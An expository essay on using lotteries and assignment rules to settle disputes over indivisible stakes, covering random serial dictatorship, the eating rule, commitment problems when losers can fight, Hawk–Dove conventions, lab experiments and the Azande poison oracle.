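When claimants choose in a random order, lying never helps, because each has one turn and can't do better than take what it wants most. But the random order can cause envy. In this example, B values its own chances at 65 and A's, which include a 5/6 chance of the port, at 75. Under the eating rule with honest rankings, no claimant prefers another's chances to its own.

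Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that a rule can't always be ordinally efficient if honesty is always the best strategy and claimants with the same ranking get the same chances. Chun and Yun later found that this remains true under a weaker requirement of honesty, according to *On Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (2025). *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) proves that if a rule always makes honesty the best strategy and rules out envy, its results must sometimes leave room for a swap that would help everyone. In *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, Basteck (2025) showed that random serial dictatorship is the only rule that treats equals equally, never leaves room for such a swap, and never makes an outcome less likely when every claimant comes to rank it at least as high as before.

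The random order is probably the safer choice for a handful of hostile governments. Under the eating rule, claimants do best by reporting their preferences honestly when there are enough claimants and items, but governments that have argued over the same port for years know each other's preferences well enough to work out which lie would benefit them. The loss from using a random order may also be small compared with the losses from a war. In the four-claimant example, each claimant loses 5 under the random order and might lose 20 in a fight.

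### Turning chances into a draw

If the claimants choose the eating rule, they still need a way to hand out whole items at the chances in the table. Separate draws for the port, the mine and the forest won't do, because B could win all three. They need a single draw between complete ways of sharing out the items. For the three claimants above, this one works:

| Chance | Port | Mine | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
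| 1/2 | A | B | C |
| 1/4 | A | C | B |
| 1/4 | B | C | A |

To find the lottery, the claimants start with any complete assignment that uses only chances above zero, such as A with the port, B with the mine and C with the forest. The smallest of those three chances is a half, so they give this assignment a probability of a half and subtract a half from each of the three entries. They then repeat the process with what is left. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that this works for any table of chances in which every row and every column adds up to 1. The claimants could then draw one of the assignments according to their probabilities, using a public random number or a multi-party coin flip.

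Budish, Che and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, extended the theorem to cases where a claimant can receive several items and the draw has to respect other limits. For example, a rule that nobody may have both of two ports causes no trouble, because it applies to part of one claimant's row. In general, the limits must sort into two groups so that, within each group, any two limits either cover separate parts of the table or one lies inside the other. The limits on claimants usually form one group and the limits on items the other.

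A peace settlement might need a limit that a lottery can't always guarantee. Suppose A and B are allies, and the others insist that the two of them hold no more than one port between them. In the table of chances, this limit covers part of A's row but also cells outside it, and the same is true of each port's column. Budish and colleagues proved that with limits like this, there is no general guarantee that a table which respects the limits on average can be carried out by a lottery that respects them in every outcome.

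### A market in chances

Rankings leave out how much more a claimant wants one item than another. Suppose all three claimants rank the port first, the mine second and the forest last. Any rule that uses only rankings and treats claimants with the same ranking equally has to give each a one-third chance of each item. But suppose all three value the port at 100 and the forest at 0, while A values the mine at 80 and B and C value it at 20. Equal chances are then worth 60 to A and 40 to each of the others. If A took the mine and B and C tossed a coin for the port, A would get 80 and the others would expect 50 each.

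In 1979 Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed a market that can find such arrangements. Each claimant gets the same amount of artificial money, which can only buy chances of getting each good, and prices adjust until all the chances are taken. Suppose each claimant has 1 unit, and a sure claim to the port costs 2 units, the mine 1 and the forest nothing. A buys a sure claim to the mine, and B and C each buy a 50% chance of the port and take a 50% chance of the forest. Nobody envies anyone else's chances, since all have the same money and face the same prices, and no other set of chances would be better for everyone.

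Other prices also clear the market in this example. If the port costs 2.5 and the mine 0.5, A can buy a three-quarters chance of the mine and a one-quarter chance of the port, which together are worth 85 to it. B and C are left with 40 each, no better than with equal chances. The claimants may therefore end up bargaining over the prices. A can also lie. If it says the mine is worth only 40 to it, it would seem to prefer a half chance of the port to a certainty of the mine at the first set of prices. Those prices would then no longer clear the market, but prices of 2.5 and 0.5 still would.

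*A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities*, by He, Miralles and colleagues, notes that the systems in use collect only rankings, although asking claimants how strongly they prefer each good could sometimes make everyone better off. In 2013 Budish and colleagues knew of only one practical use of either the eating rule or the market, which was to divide an estate.

### Fairness after the draw

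A draw that is fair beforehand can still have a very lopsided result. For example, two claimants could toss a coin for four items and give all of them to the winner. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020; Aziz is also an author of the published version) looked for fair draws whose results are also reasonably fair. Their test for results is envy-freeness up to one good, which means that if one claimant envies another, removing some single item from the other's share would end the envy.

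Their method runs the eating rule in rounds. In each round, the claimants eat until each has one item's worth, then hold a draw that gives each of them a whole item. They repeat this with the remaining items. Suppose A ranks the port first, then the mine, the forest and the pasture, while B ranks the port first, then the forest, the mine and the pasture. In the first round, a coin toss decides whether A gets the port and B the forest, or A gets the mine and B the port. They then toss for the better of the two remaining items. If A wins both tosses, A gets the port and the mine, and B gets the forest and the pasture. Even then, B would prefer its own share to A's if A didn't have the port, because B ranks the forest above the mine.

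Freeman and colleagues proved that this method is always free of envy before the draw and passes their test afterwards. But it can waste value, and they proved that some of this waste is unavoidable. Say A values the port at 10 and the mine at 20, while B values them at 10 and 30. Only results that give each claimant one item pass the test. Giving A the mine and B the port is wasteful, because if A took the port and they tossed a coin for the mine, A would do just as well on average and B would do better. Ruling that result out means A gets the port every time, which is worth 10 to A, less than half of the 30 it places on both items together.

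Later work has strengthened these results without removing the conflict. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) describes a recent result for claimants who each put only two different values on items. A draw can then avoid both waste and envy beforehand, and also pass a stricter test afterwards: if one claimant envies another's share, removing any one item from that share must end the envy. Items that are worth more together, such as a port and the railway that serves it, are harder to share out. *Efficiency, Envy and Incentives* (2025) notes that no earlier method for handing out bundles combined good fairness and efficiency both before and after the draw.

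All this is little comfort to a claimant who loses a dispute over a single temple. If each claimant gets at most one item, every result passes Freeman and colleagues' test, because nobody would envy a winner whose only item were taken away.

### When claimants can fight

These rules assume that claimants must accept the result. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, remark that economic theory typically ignores the use of power. An exception is a model they take from Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in which the strong take what they want from the weak. Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026), in *The Market and the Jungle*, use a version in which nobody knows the order of strength in advance and every order is equally likely. The strongest claimant chooses first, the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on.

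This is random serial dictatorship, with force deciding the order instead of a draw. The model leaves out the losses from fighting. If we add a loss of 20 for each claimant in the four-claimant example, the fight is worth 35 to A, while drawing the order is worth 55 and eating is worth 60. Powell's argument for two sides seems to carry over to many, because a draw can give each way of sharing out the items the probability it would have in a war.

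As with two rivals, the draw has to favour the stronger claimants. The economists' proofs mostly deal with equal claimants, but it is possible to infer from them which guarantees would survive:

| Rule, adjusted for strength | What still holds | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, with the strong more likely to go early | Honesty is the best policy, and no swap after the draw helps everyone | Equal treatment, except between equally strong claimants |
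| Eating, with the strong eating faster at first | No other set of chances is better for everyone, going by honest rankings | Freedom from envy, since the weak may envy the strong |
| Market in chances, with more money for the strong | No other set of chances is better for everyone, if reports are honest | Freedom from envy, for the same reason |

Honesty remains the best policy in the random order only if the claimants fix the odds before anyone reports a ranking.

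None of these adjustments ensures that every claimant prefers the draw to a fight. A single measure of strength may also mislead, since a country with troops next to the port may have no way of reaching the mine. In the closest work in economics, claimants start with property of their own. *A characterization of strategy-proof probabilistic assignment rules* (2025) mentions a rule by Yılmaz that leaves nobody worse off than they started. But what a claimant could win in a war is harder to determine than what it already owns, partly because the outcome of a war depends on who else joins in.

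### Coalitions that reject the draw

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which applies the jungle model to AI, points out that the model doesn't let agents form coalitions. This omission matters a great deal when there are three or more claimants. The following argument is an inference from the arithmetic of fighting, not a result from the assignment literature.

Suppose three equally strong claimants want one temple, worth 100 to each. Any two could join forces against the third, with a 90 per cent chance of winning, but they would lose 20 between them in the fighting, win or lose. Fighting would therefore gain the pair 70 on average. A fair draw gives each claimant 33.3 on average, or 66.7 for a pair, so any two would do better to fight.

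Changing the odds doesn't help. For any one war, there is a draw that all three claimants prefer, but no draw removes every pair's reason to attack the third. Suppose A and B are about to attack C, and the three agree instead on a draw that gives A and B 45 per cent each and C 10 per cent. All of them prefer this to that war, but A and C have only 55 between them and could get 70 by attacking B. To satisfy every pair, the three claimants would need at least 105 in total, because each of the three pairs could get 70 by attacking and each claimant belongs to two pairs. The temple is worth only 100, so side payments among the three can't solve the problem either.

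If a pair had only an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth 60 to it, and a fair draw would satisfy everyone. In general, a fair draw among three equal claimants gives no pair a reason to fight as long as no pair can expect more than two-thirds of the stake from fighting, after costs.

Freeman and colleagues have a standard for coalitions called group fairness. It requires that no group could do better with the items that another group of the same size received, and it makes a similar comparison for groups of different sizes. A fair draw for the temple meets this standard, since every pair has the same two-thirds chance. Each pair would still rather fight, which the standard doesn't rule out because it compares a group's share with what others received, not with what the group could take by force.

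A pair's threat is weaker if the allies don't trust each other. If A and B drove C away from the temple, they still couldn't divide it. They would have to hold their own draw, and A may doubt that B would leave if B lost. If A thinks it would probably end up fighting B as well, it may prefer a one-in-three chance in the original draw.

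## Why the loser of the draw may fight anyway

Suppose A and B hold a fair draw for the stake of 100, B loses, and nobody disputes the result. B can accept it and get nothing, or start a fight, which is still worth 30 to it. B does better by fighting, and A would have faced the same choice if it had lost. Better odds in the draw wouldn't change this, because a party that had a 90 per cent chance and lost also has nothing.

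Both sides can work this out before the draw by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and reasoning back to the first:

1. The loser decides last. Fighting is worth 30 to it and accepting is worth 0, so it fights.
2. The winner therefore gets a fight worth 30 instead of a stake worth 100.
3. Agreeing to the draw is worth 30 to each side whether it wins or loses, the same as fighting straight away.

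Neither side saves the 20 it had hoped to, so both are indifferent to holding the draw. If organising it costs anything, they should skip it.

For the same reason, the fact that a rival has signed the agreement is weak evidence that it will respect the result. Suppose each side thinks there is a chance h that the other would accept a loss. A party that secretly plans to fight if it loses can expect 30 + 35h from the draw, because it gets at least 30 whatever happens and 70 more if it wins and its rival accepts. A party that would keep its word can expect only 15 + 35h. The first party therefore gains from signing if there is any chance that its rival would accept a loss, while the second gains only if it puts that chance above about 43 per cent.

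The reasoning doesn't apply when fighting is worth nothing or less to the loser or, more generally, when yielding is the better response to a rival who is set on fighting. But a party that weak from the start would have given up the stake without a draw. For the loser of a single draw between equal rivals to accept the result, something has to make fighting less attractive to the loser after the draw than before.

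### How a lost draw differs from a lost war

A war can leave its loser unable or unwilling to contest the result. In Powell's basic model, fighting ends with one of the two states eliminated, so no loser remains to reject the outcome. Few real wars go that far, but they often leave the loser much weaker. If B has lost most of its army and would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning a second war, that war is worth minus 10 to it, so it doesn't fight again. Losing a draw leaves B's army intact, so B may still expect to gain by fighting.

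A lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a war gives each side the same chance of getting the stake as fighting would. But the winner is less likely to keep it, because a lottery doesn't leave the loser unable to start a war, which is part of what each side hopes to achieve by fighting.

The two sides might try to disarm before the draw. But if each gives up the same share of its forces, their chances in a fight probably stay even while the fight becomes less destructive. With costs of 5 each instead of 20, the loser of the draw could expect 45 from fighting, so mutual disarmament could make the problem worse. Disarmament would help if it left the loser weaker than the winner, but then the loser would have to disarm after learning that it had lost, when it has the least reason to.

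The winner of the draw also has to worry about a surprise attack. Suppose that whoever attacks first has a 60 per cent chance of winning the fight. If the loser of the draw attacks first, it can expect 40 and the winner 20. If the winner attacks first, it can expect 40. It should wait only if it thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that the loser will accept the result. More generally, the economists Baliga and Sjostrom write that where nobody can enforce a peace treaty, a state that only wants security may attack because it fears that its opponent will strike first or is becoming too powerful.

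### Stakes that make the winner stronger

The second fear matters most when the stake is a source of power. Fearon studied bargaining over such stakes in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997). Territory is the usual case, since gaining land can make a state militarily stronger later. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights during the 1967 war.

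Suppose the stake is a mountain pass, and whoever holds it can later extract concessions worth 40 from the other side. The pass is then worth 140 to the side that gets it and minus 40 to the other. Beforehand, a fair draw is still worth 50 to each side on average, and a fight is still worth 30. But the loser of the draw now gets minus 40 if it accepts the result and 30 if it fights, so it gains 70 by fighting, compared with 30 when the stake was a temple.

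Fearon found that bargaining over territory needn't lead to war if strength rises smoothly with each bit of land. One side keeps making demands that leave the other indifferent between giving in and fighting. But war can break out if strength jumps at some point, as it might at a ridge or a river. Powell thought the jump would have to be fairly large. If war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, for example, his formula implies that the holder's chance of winning must rise by at least 25 percentage points for war to break out. An indivisible stake passes to the winner all at once, so any military advantage it brings also comes all at once.

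### The cost of defending what was won

Possession can also make a draw more secure. If A wins the temple and fortifies it until B's chance of retaking it falls to 20 per cent, B has no reason to attack. A keeps the temple but has to pay for the fortifications and soldiers. If these cost 30 over the years, winning the draw is worth 70, so the draw is worth 35 to each side beforehand, still a little better than fighting. If defence costs more than 40, both sides do better by fighting at the start.

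As Slantchev pointed out, rivals may go to war to stop paying for an armed peace. Powell cites President Eisenhower's 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the forces the United States would need to deter a Soviet attack. Eisenhower thought the cost of maintaining them indefinitely would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship, and he wondered whether the country might have a duty to start the war at the best moment. Powell notes that Eisenhower apparently believed the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried about how long it would have to keep paying. In the temple example, a winner facing defence costs of more than 70 would rather fight B once, for 30, than guard the temple against it for ever.

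Fortifications also take time to build. If B knows that the temple will be impregnable next year, it has to attack this year. Both sides could build up their forces before the draw, but they would spend resources without either gaining an advantage.

### When later draws keep the agreement going

Two rivals that expect many disputes have another reason to respect a lost draw. Suppose a new stake of 100 comes up every round. The rivals toss a coin for each one, but if either ever refuses to accept a loss, they fight over every stake from then on. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a party puts on a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. A party that has just lost can

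- accept, and get 0 now and 50 on average in every later round, which is worth 50δ/(1 − δ), or
- fight, and get 30 now and 30 in every later round, which is worth 30/(1 − δ).

Accepting is at least as good if 50δ is at least 30, so δ must be 0.6 or more. The agreement is then self-enforcing.

The threshold is the value of a fight divided by the value of a draw. If the damage from fighting is 40 per side instead of 20, a δ of 0.2 is enough. If it is only 5, δ must be at least 0.9. Draws are therefore hardest to sustain when fighting does the least damage, which is also when they prevent the least.

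This gives the rivals a reason to prefer some odds to others, which they lacked when they looked only at how to share the saving. In the earlier case, the chances in a fight are even but fighting costs A 10 and B 30, so a fight is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. With a fair coin, A needs a δ of 0.8 and B needs only 0.4, so the agreement breaks down if both have a δ of 0.7. If A instead gets a two-thirds chance in each draw, both need only 0.6. B gives up some of its saving so that A has a reason to keep the agreement.

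Whether real governments reach a δ of 0.6 depends mostly on how often new stakes appear. A government that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year reaches it only if a new stake of similar size appears at least every ten years or so. The discount factor also has to reflect the chance that there will be no next round, because a treaty might settle the border or a different government might take over. If a government would give the next round a weight of 0.9 but thinks the round has only a 60 per cent chance of happening, its δ is 0.54, which is below 0.6, so it fights.

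The threat to fight for ever is weakened because, after a few rounds of fighting, both sides would gain by making up and going back to coin tosses. A loser that expects a quick reconciliation has less to fear. With a δ of 0.8, two rounds of fighting would reduce the loser's payoff by 28.8 in today's terms, less than the 30 it gains by refusing to accept the loss, so it takes three rounds to deter it.

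None of this helps with a single decisive stake, such as the only temple, because the loser has no later draws to lose by fighting. If later stakes exist but are much smaller, the loser needs far more patience. Suppose today's stake is worth 1,000, with costs of 200 each, and every later one is worth 100 as before. The loser can get 300 by fighting today, so it will accept the draw only if δ is at least 0.94. It has even less reason to accept if the stake gives the winner control of everything else, because it can't expect to be offered a fair draw afterwards.

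Splitting a big dispute into small ones, for instance by drawing for ten border villages one year at a time, doesn't by itself keep the loser from fighting. The loser of the tenth draw has no later draws to protect, so it fights. Both sides know this at the ninth draw, so accepting a loss there can't secure a peaceful tenth. By backward induction, the same reasoning applies to every earlier draw. A series of draws can keep the peace only if nobody knows which draw will be the last, or if people don't reason this way.

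### Paying the loser

The winner can also compensate the loser. If A wins the draw and pays B 30 to accept the result, B has no reason to fight, and A keeps 70. The draw is still worth 50 to each side on average. Any payment between 30 and 70 would work, as in an outright sale.

A smaller payment isn't enough by itself. In the earlier example of two rivals that could each raise only 20, a toss with a payment of 20 was worth 50 to each side beforehand, but the loser would still rather fight, which is worth 30, than accept 20. Such a payment can still help when the rivals expect later draws. If the winner of each round pays the loser 20, the discount factor needed to keep the loser from fighting falls from 0.6 to 1/3.

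It also matters when the winner pays. If A gives B the 30 all at once, B can take the money and then fight for another 30. The payment has to be something that B loses by fighting, such as an annual sum that A pays only as long as B leaves the temple alone. A deposit that B would forfeit could also work. Suppose the temple will last indefinitely, and the annual payments are worth 30 in total. B then gains nothing by attacking in any year. A won't stop paying, because it would then face a fight worth 30 to it, instead of keeping a temple worth 70 after the payments.

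This arrangement depends on B staying strong. Suppose that after a year in possession, A would win a fight 70 per cent of the time. Fighting would then be worth only 10 to B, so A could cut the payments to match. Even if A gave B everything the temple was worth in the first year, say 5, B could count on only about 15 in all. B therefore fights immediately, which is worth 30. Powell found this same pattern behind several kinds of war, in which the side that is temporarily strong attacks because its rising rival can't promise to keep paying.

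A settlement also has to satisfy the leaders who decide whether to fight, and they may demand more than it would take to compensate their country. Powell models a case in which the faction in power is more likely to stay there if it fights and wins than if it settles. Suppose that whoever is out of office gets nothing, and that B's government has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if it accepts the lost draw and an 80 per cent chance if it wins a war. A payment of 30 is then no longer enough for the government. Using Powell's way of counting the damage, A would have to pay 48. B's opposition would also gain from a peaceful settlement, and could in principle make up the difference by promising the government a share after it leaves office, but the government has no reason to believe that promise.

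If the rivals can arrange payments like these, they might not need a draw, since A could buy out B's claim. The draw is useful when each would rather be the buyer. With a payment of 30, the buyer ends up with 70 and the seller with 30, so a coin toss is a reasonable way to decide who buys.

### A coin toss that either side could reject

*Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the coin toss was not binding. Three of its four authors also ran the experiment on a binding toss between unequal rivals. In the non-binding experiment, 198 students at a private American university played 30 rounds in fixed pairs. A journal published a later version in 2015.

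In each round, one player in each pair could win a prize of 100 francs, worth a dollar. A computer tossed a fair coin and provisionally gave the prize to one of them. Both then chose whether to accept the result. If both accepted, the winner of the toss got 100 francs and the other got nothing. If either refused, they competed for the prize by spending up to 100 francs each, in the same kind of contest as in the earlier experiment but with equal strength. In theory, each player can expect to gain 25 francs from such a contest, so a player who cares only about money should never accept a lost toss. Everyone knew there would be 30 rounds, so by backward induction, the prospect of future tosses shouldn't have given the player a reason to accept either.

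The experiment had three versions. In the first, the computer always tossed the coin. In the second, it did so only if both players asked. The third was like the second, except that each player paid 5 francs for the toss. Kimbrough and colleagues left out the first four rounds and the last one, because behaviour was less settled at the start and changed at the end.

| | Automatic toss | Optional, free toss | Optional toss costing 5 each |
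|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 22 | 31 | 46 |
| Rounds in which the pair had a toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Tosses that both players accepted | 54% | 58% | 76% |
| Rounds without conflict | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Average spending by each player in a contest | 28.6 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Average earnings per player per round | 37.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Most losers accepted getting nothing, although in theory none should have. Players also earned well above the 25 a round expected from constant fighting, but well below the 50 they could have earned by always accepting a free toss. In the running example, an honest party should agree to a draw if it thinks its rival is more than about 43 per cent likely to accept a loss, and the students accepted losses more often than that in all three versions.

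Losers who had paid the fee for a toss accepted the result significantly more often than losers who hadn't, but so few pairs were willing to pay that the version with the fee had by far the most conflict. Pairs also differed widely. One pair in the second version asked for a toss in every round and never once agreed on the result. In the third version, five pairs fought in every round that Kimbrough and colleagues analysed, yet earned more than 90 francs a round between them, the most that a pair could make by paying for tosses and accepting them. They did so by spending very little in the contests. If two players spend one franc each, the contest is itself a fair draw that costs almost nothing, and the loser can't fight over the result afterwards.

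Kimbrough and colleagues considered several reasons why paying for the toss might make losers more likely to accept the result. Players might have seen a toss they had chosen as more legitimate, but the free optional toss did not do significantly better than the automatic one. Losers might have feared revenge from angry winners, but the data gave no sign of this, and losers outspent winners in the contests in the version with the fee. Players might also have wanted to get some use out of the fee they had paid. Kimbrough and colleagues couldn't rule this out but found it implausible, because a contest was worth much more than the fee.

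They preferred the explanation that paying was a signal. Players who meant to respect the toss were more willing to pay for it, and their partners could see that they had paid. So the fee partly selected cooperative pairs, and forcing everyone to pay might not have raised acceptance. The signal probably also depended on the long series of rounds. In a single toss, a cheat gains more from taking part than an honest player does, so a fee would deter the honest player first. Over 30 rounds, a cheat is found out after one or two tosses, while two honest players can keep saving money until the end.

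The fixed pairs limit what the experiment can show about disputes between governments more than the small sums do. A loser who refused could expect to gain only about 25 cents, which a wish to be fair or to avoid a quarrel could easily outweigh, yet about two in five losers refused when the toss was free. A government that stood to gain a province would be under much more pressure to refuse. But a student who refused in round 10 also risked 20 more rounds of fighting with the same partner, at a cost of about 25 francs each. Accepting made sense if the partner was likely to do the same, whatever backward induction implied. The contests also couldn't make either player stronger or eliminate one of them.

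The thirtieth round most resembles a fight over a single temple because it was the players' last together, but the main figures exclude it. Kimbrough and colleagues report qualitatively the same results with other cut-offs, but those results are still averages over many rounds, nearly all of which were followed by another.

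## Conventions that settle contests without enforcement

The loser of a draw fights on when a fight is worth 30 to it and giving up is worth nothing. Suppose instead that each side would lose 80 by fighting, whoever wins. A fight with an even chance of winning a stake of 100 is then worth minus 30, so a side that expects its rival to fight does better to give way. The loser of a draw will therefore accept the result without being forced to, if it expects the winner to fight. Without a draw, neither side knows which of them should give way, and each may hold out in the hope that the other will.

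### The Hawk–Dove game

Game theorists call this situation Hawk–Dove, or Chicken. Each side decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to insist on the stake (hawk) or yield (dove). If both insist, they fight. If both yield, we assume each gets the stake half the time, for an average payoff of 50. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | −30, −30 | 100, 0 |
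| A yields | 0, 100 | 50, 50 |

Each side does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which only A insists and one in which only B does, but nothing in the table favours either. Two equal rivals with no way of coordinating may end up choosing at random. If a side thinks its rival will insist with probability p, then

- insisting is worth −30p + 100(1 − p), and
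- yielding is worth 50(1 − p).

The expected payoffs from insisting and yielding are equal when p is 0.625. A side does better by always insisting if its rival insists less often than that, and by always yielding if its rival insists more often. So when both sides choose at random, each insists 62.5 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of 18.75. They fight 39 per cent of the time, and on average the fights use up nearly two-thirds of the stake's value.

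Lowering the cost of fighting can make this worse. If fighting cost 55 instead of 80, each side would insist 91 per cent of the time and expect a payoff of only about 4.5. Gintis (2010) notes in *Social norms as choreography* that when the cost of injury is close to the value of the prize, the players lose almost all of that value in fighting.

### Why both sides obey the coin

Now suppose that A and B toss a coin in public. On heads, A insists and B yields, and on tails they do the reverse. This is worth 50 to each side. If the coin comes up heads,

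- B expects A to insist, so yielding gets B 0 and insisting gets it −30. B yields.
- A expects B to yield, so insisting gets A 100 and yielding gets it 50. A insists.

The coin is an example of a correlated equilibrium, an idea that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, explain it by imagining a mediator who picks one of the four outcomes at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only its own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by disobeying while the other obeys. Let a be the chance that the mediator tells both sides to insist, b that it tells only A to, c that it tells only B to, and d that it tells both to yield. A then obeys if

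- 50b ≥ 30a, when A hears "insist", and
- 30c ≥ 50d, when A hears "yield".

B's conditions are the same with b and c swapped. A fair coin meets the conditions because it sets b and c to one half and the others to zero. A mediator who always told both sides to yield would not meet them, because each side would then insist.

In some games, private advice gives players a higher average payoff than a public coin toss. In the game Duffy and Feltovich used, two players who both insist get nothing, a player who insists alone gets 9 and leaves the other 3, and two who both yield get 7 each. Tossing a coin to decide who insists gives each player an average of 6. A mediator can instead pick "only A insists", "only B insists" or "both yield" with equal probability and tell each player only their own part. A player told to yield can't tell whether the other was told the same. Yielding gives that player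 an average of 5 and insisting 4.5, so the player follows the advice, and the average payoff rises to 6⅓. Private advice doesn't help in a dispute over a temple, because two sides that both yield still have no more than 100 to share.

The odds of the coin matter when the sides decide whether to hold a draw, but not after one of them has lost. If the alternative is uncoordinated play, worth 18.75, a side should agree to any draw that gives it a better than 18.75 per cent chance of winning.

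Optimism matters after the coin toss too, because with costs of 80, a loser that puts its chance of winning a fight above 80 per cent will still fight. The loser also does better to ignore the coin and insist if it thinks the chance that the winner will insist is below 62.5 per cent.

In 1987 Aumann argued that rational players who start from the same beliefs about probabilities will always end up in a correlated equilibrium. The economist Gul objected that the assumption of shared beliefs is hard to justify. With a public coin toss, rivals can at least agree on the coin's odds, although they may still disagree about what each will do after it lands.

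### First arrival instead of a coin

Any difference between the two sides that both can see could do the coin's work. Gintis uses the rule that whoever reached a territory first insists and the newcomer yields. Suppose each side is equally likely to arrive first, and its rival follows the rule. With a stake of 100 and costs of 80, a side can expect

- 50 if it follows the rule too,
- 35 if it always insists, since it gets 100 when it is first and −30 when it is second, and
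- 25 if it always yields.

When others follow the rule that the first to arrive wins, following it is best, and nobody has to draw lots. Arriving first needn't be a sign of strength or of a better claim. The opposite rule, under which the newcomer always wins, would work as well.

Biologists had looked for conventions like this in animals since the 1970s, when Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) analysed contests between rivals that differed in some way. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, an early and striking result was that an intruder might simply withdraw if it found that a territory already had an owner.

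The best-known test used the speckled wood butterfly. Males perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they watch for females and chase away other males. The biologist Nick Davies studied them in Wytham Woods by observation and simple removal experiments, according to Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018). He netted an owner, waited until another male had taken over the patch, and then released the original owner. The new owner won every time after a brief contest, and the original owner gave up the patch he had recently defended, as one would expect if possession worked like a coin toss.

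Later researchers did not confirm this. *Game theory in biology* reports that when an owner left a patch voluntarily and another male moved in, the old owner usually won it back after an aerial contest. *Residency effects in animal contests* (Kemp and Wiklund, 2004) describes Davies's result as controversial, but also as key support for the idea of an arbitrary convention. Kemp and Wiklund concluded from their own work that residency is not an arbitrary cue in these contests.

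Something else must explain why residents usually win. They may be males that were already more likely to win contests. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* found that more active and exploratory males tended to win, while age and body form mattered little. Possession would then indicate who would win a fight, unlike a coin toss.

The Hawk–Dove game may not describe the butterflies' contests. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) let females choose between two males in an enclosure with one sunny patch, and the resident got about twice as many matings. The convention works only if a fight is worse for a male than giving up the prize, and a short chase in the air is probably much less harmful to him than losing the patch.

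### The Azande poison oracle

Leeson (2014) argues in *Oracles* that the Azande of central Africa used a random device to settle quarrels between neighbours over slights and grudges too petty for a court. He relies on the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard, who lived among them in the late 1920s. In Leeson's model, each neighbour can apologise or hold out for an apology. If both hold out, the quarrel worsens and may turn violent, so the game is Hawk–Dove.

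The Azande blamed failed crops, poor hunting and illness on witchcraft, and a man in trouble suspected neighbours with whom he was on bad terms. To find out whether one of them was responsible, he consulted an oracle called benge:

1. He fed poison to a fowl and asked the poison to kill it if the neighbour was guilty.
2. He fed poison to another fowl and asked the poison to spare it if the neighbour was guilty.
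3. If one fowl died and the other lived, he had a verdict. Otherwise he had to ask again later.

Whatever the verdict, exactly one of the two men backed down. If it was guilty, the neighbour received the dead fowl's wing, said he was sorry and had known nothing about it, and blew water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill. If it was innocent, the man who had asked resumed friendly relations.

The double test is equally likely to produce either verdict however strong the poison is, as long as both fowls run the same risk. This goes further than Leeson's argument that the test tends to produce a verdict only when the poison is about as likely to kill as to spare. Suppose the poison kills four fowls in five. A guilty verdict requires a death and then a survival, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent. An innocent verdict requires a survival and then a death, which also has a probability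 of 16 per cent. The same method can produce a fair toss from a bent coin.

Evans-Pritchard watched 49 tests, in which 22 fowls died and 27 survived. Leeson finds this impressively close to even. With so few tests, the true death rate could easily have been between about 30 and 60 per cent, but this hardly matters because of the double test. The poison also seems to have been hard to rig. Interested parties watched the operator, and Evans-Pritchard saw fowls die when the operator wanted them to live.

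The evidence that the oracle worked as a convention is weaker. Leeson had no data on how often the Azande consulted it or how many quarrels went unresolved, and he assumed the payoffs. Poison and fowls were expensive, and women could normally consult the oracle only through male relatives, so he thinks women's quarrels and those of the poor were the most likely to go unsettled.

The Azande also believed that benge was infallible. A man who thought he had bewitched his neighbour had a reason to apologise whatever the payoffs were. Leeson treats this belief as part of what made the oracle effective, and he may well be right. But it makes the Azande a poor guide to how people would treat a verdict they knew was random.

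Benge later disappeared. According to Markó's *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic*, the Azande turned to a neighbouring people's oracle, in which the operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the verdict from where it dies and how the carcass lies. Chiefs have since used bureaucratic measures to bring this oracle under their control. This suggests that its verdicts matter, but a chief who controls the oracle may also be able to choose who backs down.

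### Whether people follow random advice

Players in laboratory experiments know that the signal is random, and most of them still follow it. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, gave players private recommendations in a Hawk–Dove game. If everyone had obeyed, each player would have earned 31 on average, compared with 20 from uncoordinated play. According to Duffy and Feltovich, players obeyed roughly 80 per cent of the time and were reluctant to follow certain recommendations. They obeyed more often against robots that always followed recommendations, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma concluded that players had disobeyed because they doubted that their opponents would follow recommendations, not because they cared about the other player's payoff.

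Duffy and Feltovich tested four kinds of recommendation on 192 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each person played 40 rounds, 20 of them with recommendations, against changing opponents, and received a dollar a point for two rounds chosen at random. Each group heard only one kind of recommendation. The first was a fair coin toss between "only you insist" and "only the other insists". The second was the private advice worth 6⅓, and the third was a correlated equilibrium worse than uncoordinated play. The fourth, which was not an equilibrium, usually told both players to yield. This would have paid well if both had obeyed, but it tempted each to insist.

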